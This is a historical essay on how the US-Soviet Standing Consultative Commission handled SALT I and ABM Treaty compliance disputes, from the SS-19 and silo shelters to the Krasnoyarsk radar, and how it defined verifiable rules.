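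So Graybeal's instructions in January had been to seek an agreement that the Soviets might accept, under which any missile larger than the SS-19 would count as heavy. In effect this conceded the SS-19 itself. The commission then put the subject aside because the SALT II negotiators were working on the same definition, and Graybeal thought that bargaining in two places at once risked having to "buy the same horse twice". SALT II eventually separated light from heavy ICBMs by launch weight and throw-weight (roughly the load a missile can carry towards its targets). It set the SS-19 as the upper limit for a light ICBM, which gave both governments a clear rule and let the Soviets keep the missile.

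Congress was angrier about the SS-19 than the legal position suggested, partly because of what officials had told it. Laird had written to Jackson that the Soviets could increase the volume of their light missiles by only about 30 percent. Graybeal recalled hearing on Capitol Hill that the SS-19, if not a technical violation, certainly violated the agreement "as presented to Congress". Glenn feared that SALT II would repeat the mistake, because American officials had stated a launch weight of 90,000 kilograms and a throw-weight of 3,600 kilograms and the Soviets had said nothing. McCrory answered that these were figures for America's own future missile. Graybeal warned the senators never to take silence as agreement.

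### Shelters over American silos

Graybeal thought only one of the Soviet complaints was "real and legitimate". Since 1962, American crews had put shelters of 300 or 700 square feet over Minuteman missile silos to keep the weather out while they worked. In 1973 they began using prefabricated shelters of about 2,700 square feet during a programme to modernise and strengthen the silos. Between four and twelve silos were covered at any time, each for ten days to four weeks.

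The Soviets argued that the shelters could be deliberate concealment, which Article V of the Interim Agreement prohibited. The Americans replied that the shelters only protected against the weather. The agreement exempted existing construction practices, but this was of limited help to the Americans because the larger shelters had appeared only after both sides signed.

The United States was readier to compromise than its public position implied. Kissinger authorised Graybeal to say, if the Soviets asked for action, that Washington would change how it used the shelters as part of arrangements to clear up the other ambiguities. Graybeal later told the senators that linking compliance questions in this way was a mistake and that each should be settled on its merits.

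This dispute took more than four years to settle. In 1977 the United States cut the size of the shelters by almost half. The Soviets said the shelters still interfered with verification, and the Americans said they had done enough. The Soviets raised the issue again in the SALT II talks in November 1978, arguing that the shelters made it harder to tell launchers for the single-warhead Minuteman II from those for the multiple-warhead Minuteman III. In May 1979 the United States stopped using the shelters. SALT II then banned shelters over ICBM silos if they impeded verification.

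The Americans raised a similar complaint in early 1977, after their satellites showed a large net over a silo that the Soviets were converting at a missile test range. They said the net could hide a change in the silo's dimensions. Like the Americans in the other case, the Soviets denied breaking the rule but removed the cover. They maintained that the Interim Agreement did not apply to this activity.

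### Thirteen questions by result

The table sorts the questions on Graybeal's list by how they ended. "Explained" means the side that raised the question accepted the answer or, by the American account, appeared to accept it. "Corrected" means the other side completed an overdue obligation.

| Result | Raised by Washington | Raised by Moscow |
|---|---|---|
| Explained | Extra silos; ABM radar on Kamchatka | Radar on Shemya Island; dismantling of the ABM site at Malmstrom |
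| Stopped | SA-5 radar; growth in concealment; net over a test silo | Shelters over Minuteman silos |
| Corrected | Late dismantling of old launchers | None |
| Moved to negotiation | SS-19 missile | Retired Atlas and Titan I launchers |
| Left open | Inaccurate report on dismantled ABM test launchers | Privacy of the proceedings |

Some of these labels need qualifying. The State Department reported that Soviet concealment increased substantially during 1974 and that by early 1975 the pattern no longer seemed to be expanding, so some of the concealment may have continued, as the Heritage Foundation pointed out. The Americans found that the Soviets had reported several ABM test launchers as properly dismantled when they were not. The Americans considered the launchers militarily unimportant but asked the Soviets to take more care in future. The department's account mentions no reply and no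 further work on the launchers.

The Kamchatka case arose from a list of both countries' ABM test ranges that the American delegation gave the Soviets just before the ABM Treaty was signed. The list omitted the Kamchatka Peninsula in the Soviet Far East, where Soviet test missiles came down, and the Soviets neither confirmed nor corrected it. When a new ABM radar appeared there in October 1975, it looked as if the Soviets might be setting up a new range without permission. They answered that the range already existed in 1972, and an older ABM radar on the site supported their claim. The two sides then agreed that the Soviet Union had two ABM test ranges and that any others would need joint approval.

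The Soviets asked about 177 Atlas and Titan I launchers that the United States had retired by the end of 1966. Graybeal believed they did so mainly to offset American complaints. American officials traced what had happened to each launcher and photographed some of them. Church mentioned that one in Idaho now held pesticides. Graybeal remarked that the Soviets could look up the sales in county records or drive out and look. Buchheim was more sympathetic to the complaint. He said that some of the launchers were still substantially intact and that the United States had not destroyed them as rigorously as the later procedures required. He also doubted that Moscow would ever accept magazine articles as a substitute for its own technical means of verification. The discussion in the commission ended in mid-1975, but by Graybeal's account the Soviets continued to press the matter until SALT II exempted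 all 177.

Eleven of the thirteen questions therefore led to an explanation, a change in conduct or a transfer to the treaty negotiators. This is decent evidence that the two governments took each other's questions seriously. It is not a compliance rate, because late paperwork counts as much in the table as a possible nationwide missile defence, and a "stopped" activity may or may not have been a violation.

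The judgments about whether these questions were settled also come from the American side. The State Department wrote that it believed it had removed Soviet concerns about the Shemya radar in Alaska. It called the Malmstrom question "apparently resolved" after the Americans showed photographs of the unfinished ABM site in Montana before and after they dismantled it. A Soviet official might have judged both cases differently. The number of Soviet questions depends on the list. The State Department included a sixth, from October 1978, about the new American PAVE PAWS early-warning radars. The Americans supplied technical information, and the Soviets "took note" of it.

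The table also leaves out every suspicion that Washington chose not to raise. In 1975, for example, American officials investigated reports that Soviet lasers had blinded American satellites, and concluded that the radiation came from fires along broken gas pipelines. The Heritage Foundation wrote that military analysts found this unconvincing, because the radiation was far stronger than a fire would produce. Since the United States never raised the matter with the Soviets, the commission's record cannot help settle the dispute.

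### The critics and the commissioners

By 1977 Laird had left office and was accusing the Soviets in *Reader's Digest* of violating their treaties repeatedly and "contemptuously". The Heritage Foundation was more careful, conceding that many of the disputed acts broke no rule but arguing that they still showed how Moscow approached arms control. It said the Soviets avoided precise language wherever it would have restricted a weapon they planned to build, and then exploited the gaps. In its view, legal argument in the commission gave this conduct a respectable defence and let the Soviets carry on until they had what they needed, then stop and receive credit for complying. In the cases of the net at the test range and the SA-5, Heritage suspected that they had stopped because they had finished. It wanted the side that hid something to have to prove that it was allowed.

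The Senate Foreign Relations Committee asked Buchheim to comment on a Soviet reply to an earlier article by Laird. In a written answer limited to the compliance questions, he said that "in all cases" either the Soviets had stopped the practice in question or later information had allayed American concerns, and that no practice had affected the strategic balance. That is too generous, because the Soviets did not stop deploying the SS-19 and no later information allayed the concern about its size. The United States accepted that size as the limit in the next treaty. Graybeal said he knew of no Soviet violation of the SALT I agreements, which is true only if the dismantling procedures do not count as part of them.

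His argument about incentives was better. He thought the Soviets would not sign an agreement they had to break to reach their military goals, although they would push it to its limits and test American resolve. Cheating always carried some risk of discovery, and a question in the commission reminded the Soviets of that risk. Cheating could also delay a weapons programme, raise its cost and make the weapon less reliable if engineers could not test it in the best way.

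The minutes of the National Security Council provide a partial check on whether officials publicly excused conduct they privately condemned. On the silos, the SS-19 and the SA-5, Ford's advisers gave accounts in private that were close to what the State Department later published. But the advisers were hardly neutral. Kissinger had helped negotiate the first agreements and was working on the next one, and he told the meeting that Jackson was using compliance questions to build a case against it.

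Graybeal told the senators that the "spirit of the agreement" was an American invention and that only the letter counted with the Soviets. Heritage, in the other camp, reached much the same conclusion about unilateral statements and wanted negotiators to spell out the critical terms of the next treaty precisely.

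## How commissions turned treaty language into checkable rules

The SCC could define some critical terms after the treaties were in force. Between 1974 and 1985 it wrote a small set of rules, most of which turned general promises into requirements that an analyst could check with satellite photographs. It did this better for launchers than for radars.

### Taking a launcher out of the count

The dismantling procedures of 3 July 1974 consisted of two protocols, one for offensive weapons and one for ABM systems. The commission finished them in June, and Kissinger, by then also Secretary of State, signed them in Moscow with the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko.

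Crews can repair a lot of damage to a silo because it is mostly a deep hole. The commission therefore agreed, in its procedures for offensive arms, that putting a dismantled launcher back into service should take substantially longer than building a new one. A government that wanted to cheat would then gain nothing from its old sites, because it could dig a new silo sooner, and the other side was already using satellites to look for new silos.

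An analyst cannot tell from above how long a repair would take, so the procedures also listed physical steps. The steps for offensive arms were still secret in 1979, but those for ABM systems give an idea of them. For surplus silos at test ranges, *Procedures Governing Dismantling or Destruction, and Notification Thereof, for ABM Systems* required crews to dismantle or destroy the structures above ground and the headworks at the mouth of the silo, and to remove the launch rails. Crews could fill the hole with earth only after six months. The text gives no reason for the wait, but the delay would have left the open silo visible to satellites.

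Graybeal told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that the American negotiators had asked for very rigorous dismantling steps and got about 80 percent of them. He pointed out that the United States was not the one dismantling anything. The strict procedures later caused difficulty for the United States, when the Soviets applied them to its retired Atlas and Titan I launchers.

### From sea trials to an empty silo

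The rule on replacing old launchers with submarine launchers applied to Soviet submarine launchers above 740 and up to 950, so it could cover at most 210 replacements.

Suppose that the Soviet fleet has exactly 740 launchers and that a new submarine with 16 tubes leaves port for sea trials on 1 March. Movement within the port does not count. That day, the 16 tubes are added to the total, and the Soviets must begin dismantling 16 older launchers. These can be launchers for the SS-7 and SS-8, two early ICBMs, or tubes on older submarines. By 1 July, crews must have finished every prescribed step on all 16. When the next session opens in Geneva, the Soviet delegation hands over its notification, and the Americans compare it with their photographs.

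The old silos are easy to watch because they do not move and demolition above ground is visible. Work inside the shaft is harder to confirm. The submarine's departure, which starts the time allowed for dismantling, is a single event that a satellite can miss. This may partly explain why American analysts set their estimate too low in 1975. McCrory said the analysts had noted at the time that one more submarine could have gone on sea trials.

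### Replacements and warnings

The ABM Treaty let both countries modernise their missile defences, which raised the question of when an old component stopped counting. The two commissioners answered it on 28 October 1976 in the Standing Consultative Commission's *Supplementary Protocol to the Protocol on Procedures Governing Replacement, Dismantling or Destruction*. The attached procedures covered the replacement of components within a defended area and each country's one permitted move to a different area. According to NTI, a country could announce such a move only in a year when the treaty's five-yearly review was due.

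A companion text, the Standing Consultative Commission's *Agreed Statement Regarding Section III, Paragraph 5 of the Procedures*, dealt with the radars of the systems then in service. Each side had to dismantle a replaced radar "without unreasonable delays" and finish within one year of starting. The first requirement was as vague as the treaty's "shortest possible" period, but the other side could check whether the one-year limit was met. The rules were of little immediate use to the United States, whose only ABM site, at Grand Forks in North Dakota, became inactive the same year.

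The commission also worked on the 1971 agreement on accidental nuclear war, in which the two countries promised each other immediate warnings. The United States raised the subject in early 1975, which led to a protocol meant to make the warnings easier and faster to send. Buchheim said the protocol entered into force on 30 March 1977. The official history printed with his testimony gives September 1976, which may have been the date of signature.

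A promise to send a warning is harder to verify than a promise to demolish a silo. A government that receives a warning can check when it arrived and whether it followed the agreed form. But if no warning comes, the government cannot tell whether nothing happened or the other side withheld a warning.

### What counts as a test

The phrase "tested in an ABM mode" was the hardest to define. The ABM Treaty applied it to whole types of radar, so one test of an air defence radar could bring every radar of that type under the treaty's limits, including those already deployed around the country. Both sides therefore had reason to want a narrow, clear definition.

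In 1977 and 1978, the United States and the Soviet Union discussed what counts as testing "in an ABM mode", and they initialled a definition on 1 November 1978. The Standing Consultative Commission's *Agreed Statement Regarding Certain Provisions of Articles II, IV, and VI* defines a test by what the equipment does. A launcher counts as tested if it has launched an ABM interceptor. An interceptor counts as tested if an ABM radar has guided it after such a launch or during an attempt to intercept a strategic missile. The result of the attempt makes no difference, so neither side could avoid the rule by saying that its interceptor had missed.

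For a radar there are three possibilities:

- It tracks a strategic missile and guides an interceptor towards it.
- It tracks and guides an interceptor.
- It tracks a strategic missile while working together with an ABM radar that is doing either of these things.

The statement exempts radars for early warning, for tracking objects in space and for verification, as well as radars that a country builds and uses only as instruments for weapons tests. A radar does not count as an ABM radar merely because a missile passes through its field of view during normal operation.

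Another section of the 1978 statement closed the loophole for instrumentation radars that the SA-5 case had exposed. A country could still use air defence radars as instruments at ABM test ranges, but not to measure strategic missiles in flight. If the Soviets had repeated their activity of 1973 and 1974 after this, giving their old explanation would have meant admitting a violation.

The statement also named the two existing ABM test ranges in each country, including the one on Kamchatka. A party that set up a new range had to report its location within 30 days of starting construction, not counting excavation.

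*Statement by Commissioner Buchheim* (Buchheim, 1978) added a numerical limit on a radar's "potential", its average power in watts multiplied by its antenna area in square metres. Phased-array instrumentation radars, which steer their beams electronically, could stand only at ABM test ranges if their potential exceeded three million. A radar with an average power of 100,000 watts and a 30-square-metre antenna would be exactly at that limit. Those at or below it could stand anywhere, provided they did not measure strategic missiles. The Soviet commissioner made a matching statement, published as *Statement by Commissioner Ustinov* (Ustinov, 1978).

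One remaining weakness was the two sides' promise to "refrain from concurrent testing" of air defence and ABM equipment at the same range. An outside observer may be able to detect that a radar is on, but whether its crew is testing it or guarding the range depends on their purpose. In June 1985 the Standing Consultative Commission's *Common Understanding* (1985) changed the rule so that neither party would launch a strategic missile towards such a range, or an ABM interceptor from it, while air defence components there were operating.

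The new rule had one exception, for a hostile or unidentified aircraft that appeared during a launch. Each country decided for itself whether an aircraft was unidentified, but if it used the exception, it had to describe the event to the other side within 30 days. A long run of these reports would have looked suspicious.

The Los Angeles Times' *U.S., Soviets Sign 2 Arms ‘Understandings’* reported that Washington announced this text together with another on the 1971 agreement. The table applies the four tests of a verifiable commitment to the commission's main documents.

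| Document | Is the item defined? | Can the other side detect the act? | Is there a date? | Where do doubts go? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dismantling procedures, 1974 | Yes | Mostly; work inside a silo is hard to see | Four months from sea trials for replaced launchers | SCC, with reports each session |
| ABM replacement procedures, 1976 | Yes | Mostly; radars and launch sites are large and fixed | One year for radars then in service | SCC |
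| Notification protocol, 1977 | Yes, through the 1971 agreement | Only if the message arrives | Immediate | SCC |
| Statement on ABM testing, 1978 | Yes, with several exemptions | Partly; a radar's purpose may be unclear | In use from 1 November 1978; 30 days to report a new range | SCC |
| Understanding on air defence, 1985 | Yes | Yes, if sensors cover both the launch and the radar | In use from 6 June 1985; 30 days to explain an exception | SCC |

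The last column is the least impressive, because under every document doubtful cases go back to the same two delegations. The 1978 statement calls for them to settle these cases "on a mutually acceptable basis", so a government that benefited from an ambiguity could decline to agree.

### How exact should a rule be?

Graybeal defended the loose wording on tests "in an ABM mode" in September 1979, ten months after the commission, under his successor, had defined the phrase in detail. He seems to have accepted the need for a definition, since he also said that the two sides had to clarify the exemption for instrumentation radars.

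The two positions are largely compatible. Graybeal worried that the other side would design around a quantitative limit, but the 1978 statement relies mainly on functions. It is difficult to develop a missile defence without guiding an interceptor, so a rule about guidance is hard to design around. Graybeal's objection does apply to Buchheim's figure of three million, because a government could build an instrumentation radar with a potential of 2.9 million and put it anywhere without breaking the rules.

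The compliance record is the best argument for exact rules. Graybeal could call the late dismantling in 1976 a clear violation because the procedures set a deadline, but there was no agreed definition to support the complaint about the SS-19.

In its study of the compliance cases, the Heritage Foundation took the view that such gaps were deliberate. If so, a commission will get its definition only when the other side no longer needs the ambiguity. The SA-5 case fits this view, since the activity stopped in 1975 and the definition came in 1978. But the two governments may simply have needed three years to agree on a complicated technical text.

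Detailed rules can also produce breaches that don't matter. For example, the Americans complained about the report on ABM test launchers that the Soviets had dismantled in 1972, two years before the procedures existed. After 1976 the Americans kept finding small discrepancies at old ICBM sites where every launcher was already unusable. Graybeal thought watching these nearly dismantled sites so closely wasted intelligence resources the United States needed elsewhere.

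Even so, the commission was probably right to be exact about dismantling. Analysts can spend less time on a trivial discrepancy, but if the rules set no deadline for dismantling, they cannot add one after the other side has delayed.

### An agreed starting count

SALT I left the commission with few basic numbers to work from. Article I of the Interim Agreement banned new ICBM silos but did not specify how many already existed (*Treaty Between the USA and the USSR*, 1972). The Kamchatka dispute arose in a similar way, because the two sides had never agreed on a list of test ranges.

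For SALT II the two governments signed a separate memorandum on 18 June 1979 that set out an agreed data base, and the treaty made the SCC responsible for keeping it current. At every regular session, each side would notify the other of changes in ten categories:

- ICBM launchers, with separate counts for fixed launchers and for those with multiple-warhead missiles
- SLBM launchers, with a separate count for those with multiple-warhead missiles
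- heavy bombers, with separate counts for those equipped for cruise missiles with a range above 600 kilometres and those equipped only for ballistic missiles
- ballistic missiles carried by bombers, with a separate count for those with multiple warheads

An agreed starting number narrows later arguments. Suppose both sides accept a figure of 1,400 launchers in one category, and the Soviets then report 20 removals and five additions. The new figure should be 1,385. If American analysts count 1,390, the commission can look for the source of the five-launcher discrepancy in the reported removals and additions. Without the agreed figure, the Soviets could reply that the Americans had counted wrongly from the start.

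A declaration also commits a government to a stated total. A government might have an innocent reason for keeping an undeclared launcher secret, but it would find a false total submitted in Geneva much harder to explain once a photograph contradicted it.

The SALT II data base gave totals for each category but no locations, so an analyst who found an unfamiliar silo could not check whether the Soviets had declared it. START and New START later required far more detailed declarations. SALT II never entered into force, so the duty to update the data base never became legally binding, although the SCC had already begun drafting dismantling procedures for the treaty in early 1979.

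### What a commission could settle without ratification

On 3 July 1974, the two governments signed both the dismantling procedures and the protocol that cut each country's defended ABM sites from two to one. The procedures took effect at once, but the protocol needed ratification. It entered into force on 24 May 1976, almost 23 months later, according to the treaty record published by the United Nations (1977).

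Article XIII of the ABM Treaty required the commission to agree on procedures for dismantling, so it already had the authority to write them. Article XIV required amendments to enter into force the same way the treaty had, by ratification. Graybeal explained that the executive branch had sent the procedures to Congress for information only, because they created "no new obligation in terms of limits".

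The protocol on sites divided the work in the same way. Its text (Ford Library copy, 1974) changed the limit but left the method of dismantling and notification to the SCC. This let the commission deal with technical matters without a Senate vote each time.

Graybeal's test is easy to apply to numbers but harder to apply to definitions, because a new definition can change what an old limit covers. The 1978 statement barred some uses of air defence radars that the treaty had not mentioned. It is more convincing to see this as implementation than as an additional restriction, because Article VI already banned testing such radars in an ABM mode, and the new rule stayed close to the article's purpose by making that ban easier to check. But two commissioners brought the rule into force by initialling it, and Article XIII does not specify how far a clarification may go before it becomes an amendment.

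### The 1997 agreements and the end of the commission

The ABM Treaty limited defences against strategic missiles but not theatre missile defences, which counter shorter-range missiles. Where to draw the line between the two became a much larger question in the 1990s, because an interceptor good enough to stop shorter-range missiles might also stop some strategic ones. The Congressional Research Service's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty Demarcation and Succession Agreements* reports that Russia feared the United States would use such systems against Russian strategic missiles and so weaken Russia's nuclear deterrent.

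The negotiators drew the line by interceptor speed. The treaty would not limit systems whose interceptors flew slower than three kilometres per second, as long as nobody tested them against targets that flew faster than five kilometres per second or had a range above 3,500 kilometres. The same limits on test targets applied to faster interceptors, which neither side could base in space. But each government would decide for itself whether its faster systems complied with the treaty.

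Radars can measure the speed and range of a test target, so this part of the agreement was reasonably verifiable. Russia worried most about the faster interceptors, and the two sides agreed about testing these but not about what the treaty allowed. If a commissioner had complained about one of them, the United States would have replied that it had already judged its own system to be legal.

The commission could not settle the political question alone. According to the Acronym Institute, Bill Clinton and Boris Yeltsin reached the main understandings on faster systems at Helsinki in March 1997, and the SCC then turned them into a text. The delegations referred the package to their governments for approval. On 26 September the commissioners signed the two statements on missile defence, while the foreign ministers signed a memorandum making Russia, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine the Soviet Union's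 successors under the treaty. The package never entered into force. It would have changed the treaty's membership and settled which weapons its central ban covered, which went far beyond procedural questions such as when crews may fill in a silo.

Later US plans required changing the treaty, not just clarifying it. According to NTI, the United States proposed in January 2000 to amend the treaty to permit a limited national defence with a site in Alaska. Early warning radars would have taken on ABM functions, although the 1978 statement had exempted them on the understanding that they were a different kind of radar. Russia preferred to keep the treaty as it was.

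The old rules still had some force in 2001. That July, a Pentagon review group warned that planned tests could violate the treaty, in one case because ABM radars and other radars would work together during an interceptor test. Officials said they would postpone or change any test that broke the rules. But President George W. Bush wanted to build a missile defence without the treaty's limits, and on 13 December he gave the required six months' notice of withdrawal. The withdrawal took effect on 13 June 2002, and the SCC's work ended with the treaty.

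## Why consultation failed over the Krasnoyarsk radar

The commission's 1978 statement left early-warning radars out of its definition of ABM testing. The ABM Treaty separately limited where a country could build them. In July 1983 an American satellite photographed a very large one under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, far from any border. The two delegations argued about it in Geneva for the next five years without settling the dispute.

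### A rule about place and a rule about purpose

An early-warning radar detects missiles in flight and gives a government a few more minutes to react. If it stands inland and faces across the country, it may also be able to track warheads towards their targets and help direct interceptors. Article VI(b) of the ABM Treaty therefore allowed new early-warning radars only "along the periphery of its national territory and oriented outward" (text from the University of Minnesota Human Rights Library). Because large radars take years to build, the restriction also gave each side time to respond if the other started building one in the wrong place, a sign that a nationwide missile defence might follow.

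Agreed Statement F, attached to the treaty, covered large phased-array radars of every kind. *National Security Decision Directive 313* (in Foreign Relations of the United States), which contains Washington's instructions for a 1988 review of the treaty, lists the five uses that the statement permitted. A country could build such radars at its permitted ABM site, at its ABM test ranges, and on its borders for early warning. It could also build them anywhere, facing in any direction, to track objects in space or to verify arms control agreements.

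A satellite photograph shows where a radar stands and which way it faces, but analysts have to infer its purpose. A government that built an early-warning radar in a forbidden place could therefore call it a space-tracking radar.

The Soviet Union apparently chose the site near Krasnoyarsk to save money. Michael Krepon, an American arms control analyst, retells the story in Arms Control Wonk's *Krasnoyarsk* (2019), drawing on a book by two former Soviet experts, Aleksandr Savel'yev and Nikolay Detinov. The Soviets needed to cover the approach from the north-east. A legal site such as Norilsk had brutal weather and no infrastructure, while building near Krasnoyarsk was much easier. After long internal debate, the defence minister, Dmitri Ustinov, and the General Staff swayed the decision towards the cheaper site. The Soviets could publicly justify the radar as a space-tracking station, and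 Krepon notes that this was not entirely false.

### The exchange in Geneva

By the time the Americans saw the radar, the Soviets had been building it for several years. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Site--Arms Issue Symbol* (1985) attributes the delay in detecting it to cloud and the long Siberian nights. The radar stood more than 700 kilometres from the nearest border and faced north-east across some 4,600 kilometres of Soviet territory.

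The American commissioner, General Richard Ellis, raised the radar in the SCC the same year. His Soviet counterpart was Viktor Starodubov, a veteran of the 1972 talks. Their exchange became public because *Siberian radar facility called most serious ABM violation* (Gertz, 1985) quoted a secret American report that officials had leaked to the *Washington Times*. Ellis said the radar broke the rule on siting and asked the Soviets to stop work until the two sides resolved the question. Starodubov refused and called the charge groundless. He said the radar would track manned Soviet spacecraft and help verify agreements on the use of outer space, uses that would fall under the two exemptions with no limit on location.

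Ellis replied that the radar closely resembled others that the Soviets themselves had described as early-warning radars, that it filled an obvious gap in their warning network, and that it could not track Soviet spacecraft during launch or landing from its location. The Americans later added that the antenna pointed at the horizon, as an early-warning radar's needs to, and would detect satellites in medium and high orbits only occasionally. The Soviets suggested that the beam would point at a different angle from the antenna's face, but this did not persuade the Americans.

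Up to this point the commission had worked much as its founders intended. Within months of the discovery, Ellis had asked his question, received an official explanation and said why he did not believe it. But he could not insist on seeing the plans or the site, because each side volunteered only what it chose. No neutral engineer was available to judge how well the radar could track satellites, and the commission could decide nothing without the consent of the government building it, so Starodubov could give the same answer at every session while construction continued.

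The commission kept meeting on schedule throughout. The 1988 instructions refer to its thirty-fourth session, which works out to about two sessions a year since 1973, so no one could have detected the deadlock by counting meetings.

### From the commission to Congress

In January 1984 President Ronald Reagan sent Congress a public report on Soviet non-compliance, which Congress had required by law. It covered seven matters and found that the radar "almost certainly" violated the ABM Treaty (Reagan Library, 1984). The next report, dated 1 February 1985 (Reagan Library, 1985), dropped the qualification. An independent advisory committee had also written a report, which Reagan held for ten months and then passed on without endorsing. Time's *A report on arms infractions* quoted the Arms Control Association calling the committee's findings "largely stale claims".

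The Soviet Union responded publicly to the public charges. After another report in December 1985, the Soviet news agency Tass complained of an "anti-Soviet song and dance", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Call Arms Pact Charges New U.S. 'Song, Dance'*.

The administration's legal position had broad support outside the administration. Gerard Smith, a former SALT negotiator, rejected the Soviet explanation in print, and Paul Warnke, Carter's chief SALT negotiator, told Congress that the radar was a violation. In February 1987 the Senate voted 93 to 2 for a resolution calling on the Soviets to dismantle the radar.

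American officials disagreed much more about the radar's military importance. Richard Perle, an assistant defence secretary, said that radars of this type were the foundation of any nationwide defence. CIA officials thought it could give early warning of an attack, although one said that its data could also feed an ABM system, according to The New York Times' *C.I.A. Says New Radar in Siberia Is 'Potentially Quite Vulnerable'* (1986). Podvig and Woolf conclude that it was unsuitable for directing interceptors and could not have contributed much to defending Soviet territory. Although the legal case was strong, the radar was therefore rather weak evidence of a planned missile defence.

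The reports also accused the Soviets of breaking SALT II, which both governments had promised to respect although it was never ratified. Washington said that the SS-25 was a second new type of light ICBM, when the treaty allowed only one, and that the Soviets were encrypting their telemetry. The treaty banned encryption only when it impeded verification, and the two sides disagreed about when it did. The two complaints were connected, because without the telemetry it was harder to tell a new missile from a modified old one. The 1984 report based one of its findings about the SS-25 on a single test.

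Reagan wrote in *Message to the Congress Transmitting a Report on Soviet Noncompliance* (1987) that the United States had raised these issues in the SCC and elsewhere for three years, and that the Soviets had corrected nothing it judged a violation. On 27 May 1986 he announced that the United States would stop observing the SALT limits on offensive weapons. The commission met in July for a special session requested by the Soviets, but Reagan did not change his decision. Much of the commission's work had concerned those limits, so it now had little left to work on except the ABM Treaty.

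### What the Soviets wrote to each other

The Soviet official Vitaly Katayev wrote in an internal note of 24 December 1986 that the radar contradicted Article VI(b) because its antenna faced inwards. He also wrote that the Americans had heard "numerous explanations" about space tracking and disputed them, according to the translation published by George Washington University.

The Soviets nonetheless tried to prove the explanation. In 1987 they let three members of the US Congress visit the site, although the ABM Treaty did not require it. According to Podvig and Woolf, the visitors largely agreed that the radar would be no good for directing interceptors, but they found that its location and orientation conflicted with the treaty and doubted that it would be much use for tracking satellites. A Soviet representative told Podvig in a 2002 interview that the Soviet side later had to concede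 this last point in the SCC.

That November, six senior officials, including the foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, and the defence minister, Dmitri Yazov, sent the Soviet leadership a paper on how to handle the American charges, *Considerations on issues relating to "violations" of the ABM Treaty* (George Washington University). They wanted to mothball the radar if the United States did the same with its new phased-array radars at Thule in Greenland and Fylingdales in England. As a last resort, they would dismantle the equipment at Krasnoyarsk if both countries promised not to leave the ABM Treaty for ten years. The other American accusations could go to the SCC. The officials evidently saw the commission as a place for lesser disputes and meant to keep Krasnoyarsk for a summit.

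The Soviet Union objected to the American radars at Thule and Fylingdales because the treaty banned new early-warning radars anywhere except on a country's own borders, and these were in other countries. The United States replied that both sites had had warning radars before 1972 and that nothing in the treaty stopped it from replacing old equipment. Podvig and Woolf think the Soviet complaint had some technical merit, but the United States refused every proposal to trade it against the Krasnoyarsk case.

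### A review without negotiation

Before the third five-yearly review of the ABM Treaty, due in 1988, Reagan's advisers disagreed about whether to declare the radar a "material breach", a violation serious enough to entitle the United States to suspend the treaty in whole or in part. Powell forwarded a paper setting out both sides (*Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs*, 1988). Supporters said that a government unwilling to use the term in such a clear case would never use it. Opponents pointed out that no agency had proposed suspending any part of the treaty, so declaring a material breach without acting on it might look weak. Twenty senators wrote to Reagan urging him to make the declaration.

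The delegation's instructions left little room for consultation. The delegation was to document the American position without negotiating, avoid technical discussions, refuse to go through the treaty article by article, and tell the Soviets that the review made the year's second SCC session unnecessary. The Soviets now wanted the second session and the Americans did not, the reverse of their positions in 1972. If the Soviets agreed to tear down the radar, however, the delegation could suggest an autumn session to clear up other complaints.

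The Soviets had also proposed sorting radars into types by their measurable characteristics, which could have produced the kind of technical rule the commission had written in the 1970s. The Americans later replied that these characteristics would not reliably distinguish ABM radars from early-warning radars, and that a radar had to be judged together with the systems around it. They may well have been right, but their position kept the two sides arguing about what radars were for.

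The ABM Treaty review lasted from 24 to 31 August and ended without a joint statement. In the Federation of American Scientists' *United States Unilateral Statement Following ABM Treaty Review* (1988), the American delegation said that the Soviets would correct the violation only in exchange for unacceptable concessions. Work on the radar had slowed, but the United States wanted it dismantled and would not conclude a START treaty while it stood. The United States also threatened to consider declaring the violation a material breach.

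The Reagan administration never carried out its threat to call the radar a material breach. Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader, said in late 1988 that the radar was being "dismantled", but Reagan's staff saw nothing new in Gorbachev's position and thought that handing the site over to scientists would not be enough. An *Editorial Note* in Foreign Relations of the United States quotes Reagan's diary for 18 January 1989, two days before he left office, where he wrote that there was no time left to declare a breach.

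### The admission

In September 1989 Shevardnadze met Secretary of State James Baker at Jackson Hole. He told Baker that the Krasnoyarsk installation was an early-warning radar, that the Soviets had chosen the site for convenience and to save money, and that they would dismantle it. Gorbachev confirmed the decision in a letter to President George H. W. Bush. In October Shevardnadze told the Soviet parliament that the station, "as big as an Egyptian pyramid", had openly violated the treaty. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Switch Stance, Admit Treaty Violation* (1989) noted that the Soviets had never finished it or put it into operation. Congress kept asking about the radar, and Bush included a special report on it in his *Letter to Congressional Leaders Transmitting the Report on Soviet Noncompliance* (1991).

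Shevardnadze implied that the military had misled the civilian leaders, who needed time to learn "the whole truth". This may be true of the first years, but it cannot explain the last two, because he had signed the November 1987 paper that treated dismantling the radar as something to bargain with. Still, his remark points to a weakness in any consultative commission. Delegates can pass on only what their governments tell them, and a ministry that has broken the rules has a strong reason to tell them little.

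### Four explanations for the failure

The commission's weakness does not seem enough to explain the failure. *SCC*, an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that called the commission a neglected tool, argued that it could succeed only when leaders on both sides wanted a solution. But the SCC had been just as weak in the 1970s, when most of its cases ended in an explanation or a change in conduct. It also tightened its rule on air defence equipment at test ranges in June 1985, during the second year of the argument over Krasnoyarsk.

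Consultation may have failed over Krasnoyarsk because the correction would have been expensive, unlike those of the 1970s, such as removing a net or giving up weather shelters. The one earlier complaint that threatened a major weapons programme was about the SS-19, which the Soviets kept. The commission had never got either government to abandon a costly project, so it had probably lacked the ability to do so from the start.

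Soviet bad faith best explains why the dispute arose. The Soviets chose the site deliberately, their cover story was false on the point that mattered, and officials kept repeating it after at least one of them had recorded the violation in writing. Their motive, though, was to save money. Reagan suggested in his reports that they might be preparing a nationwide defence. That was a reasonable worry in 1984, but later Soviet accounts do not support it.

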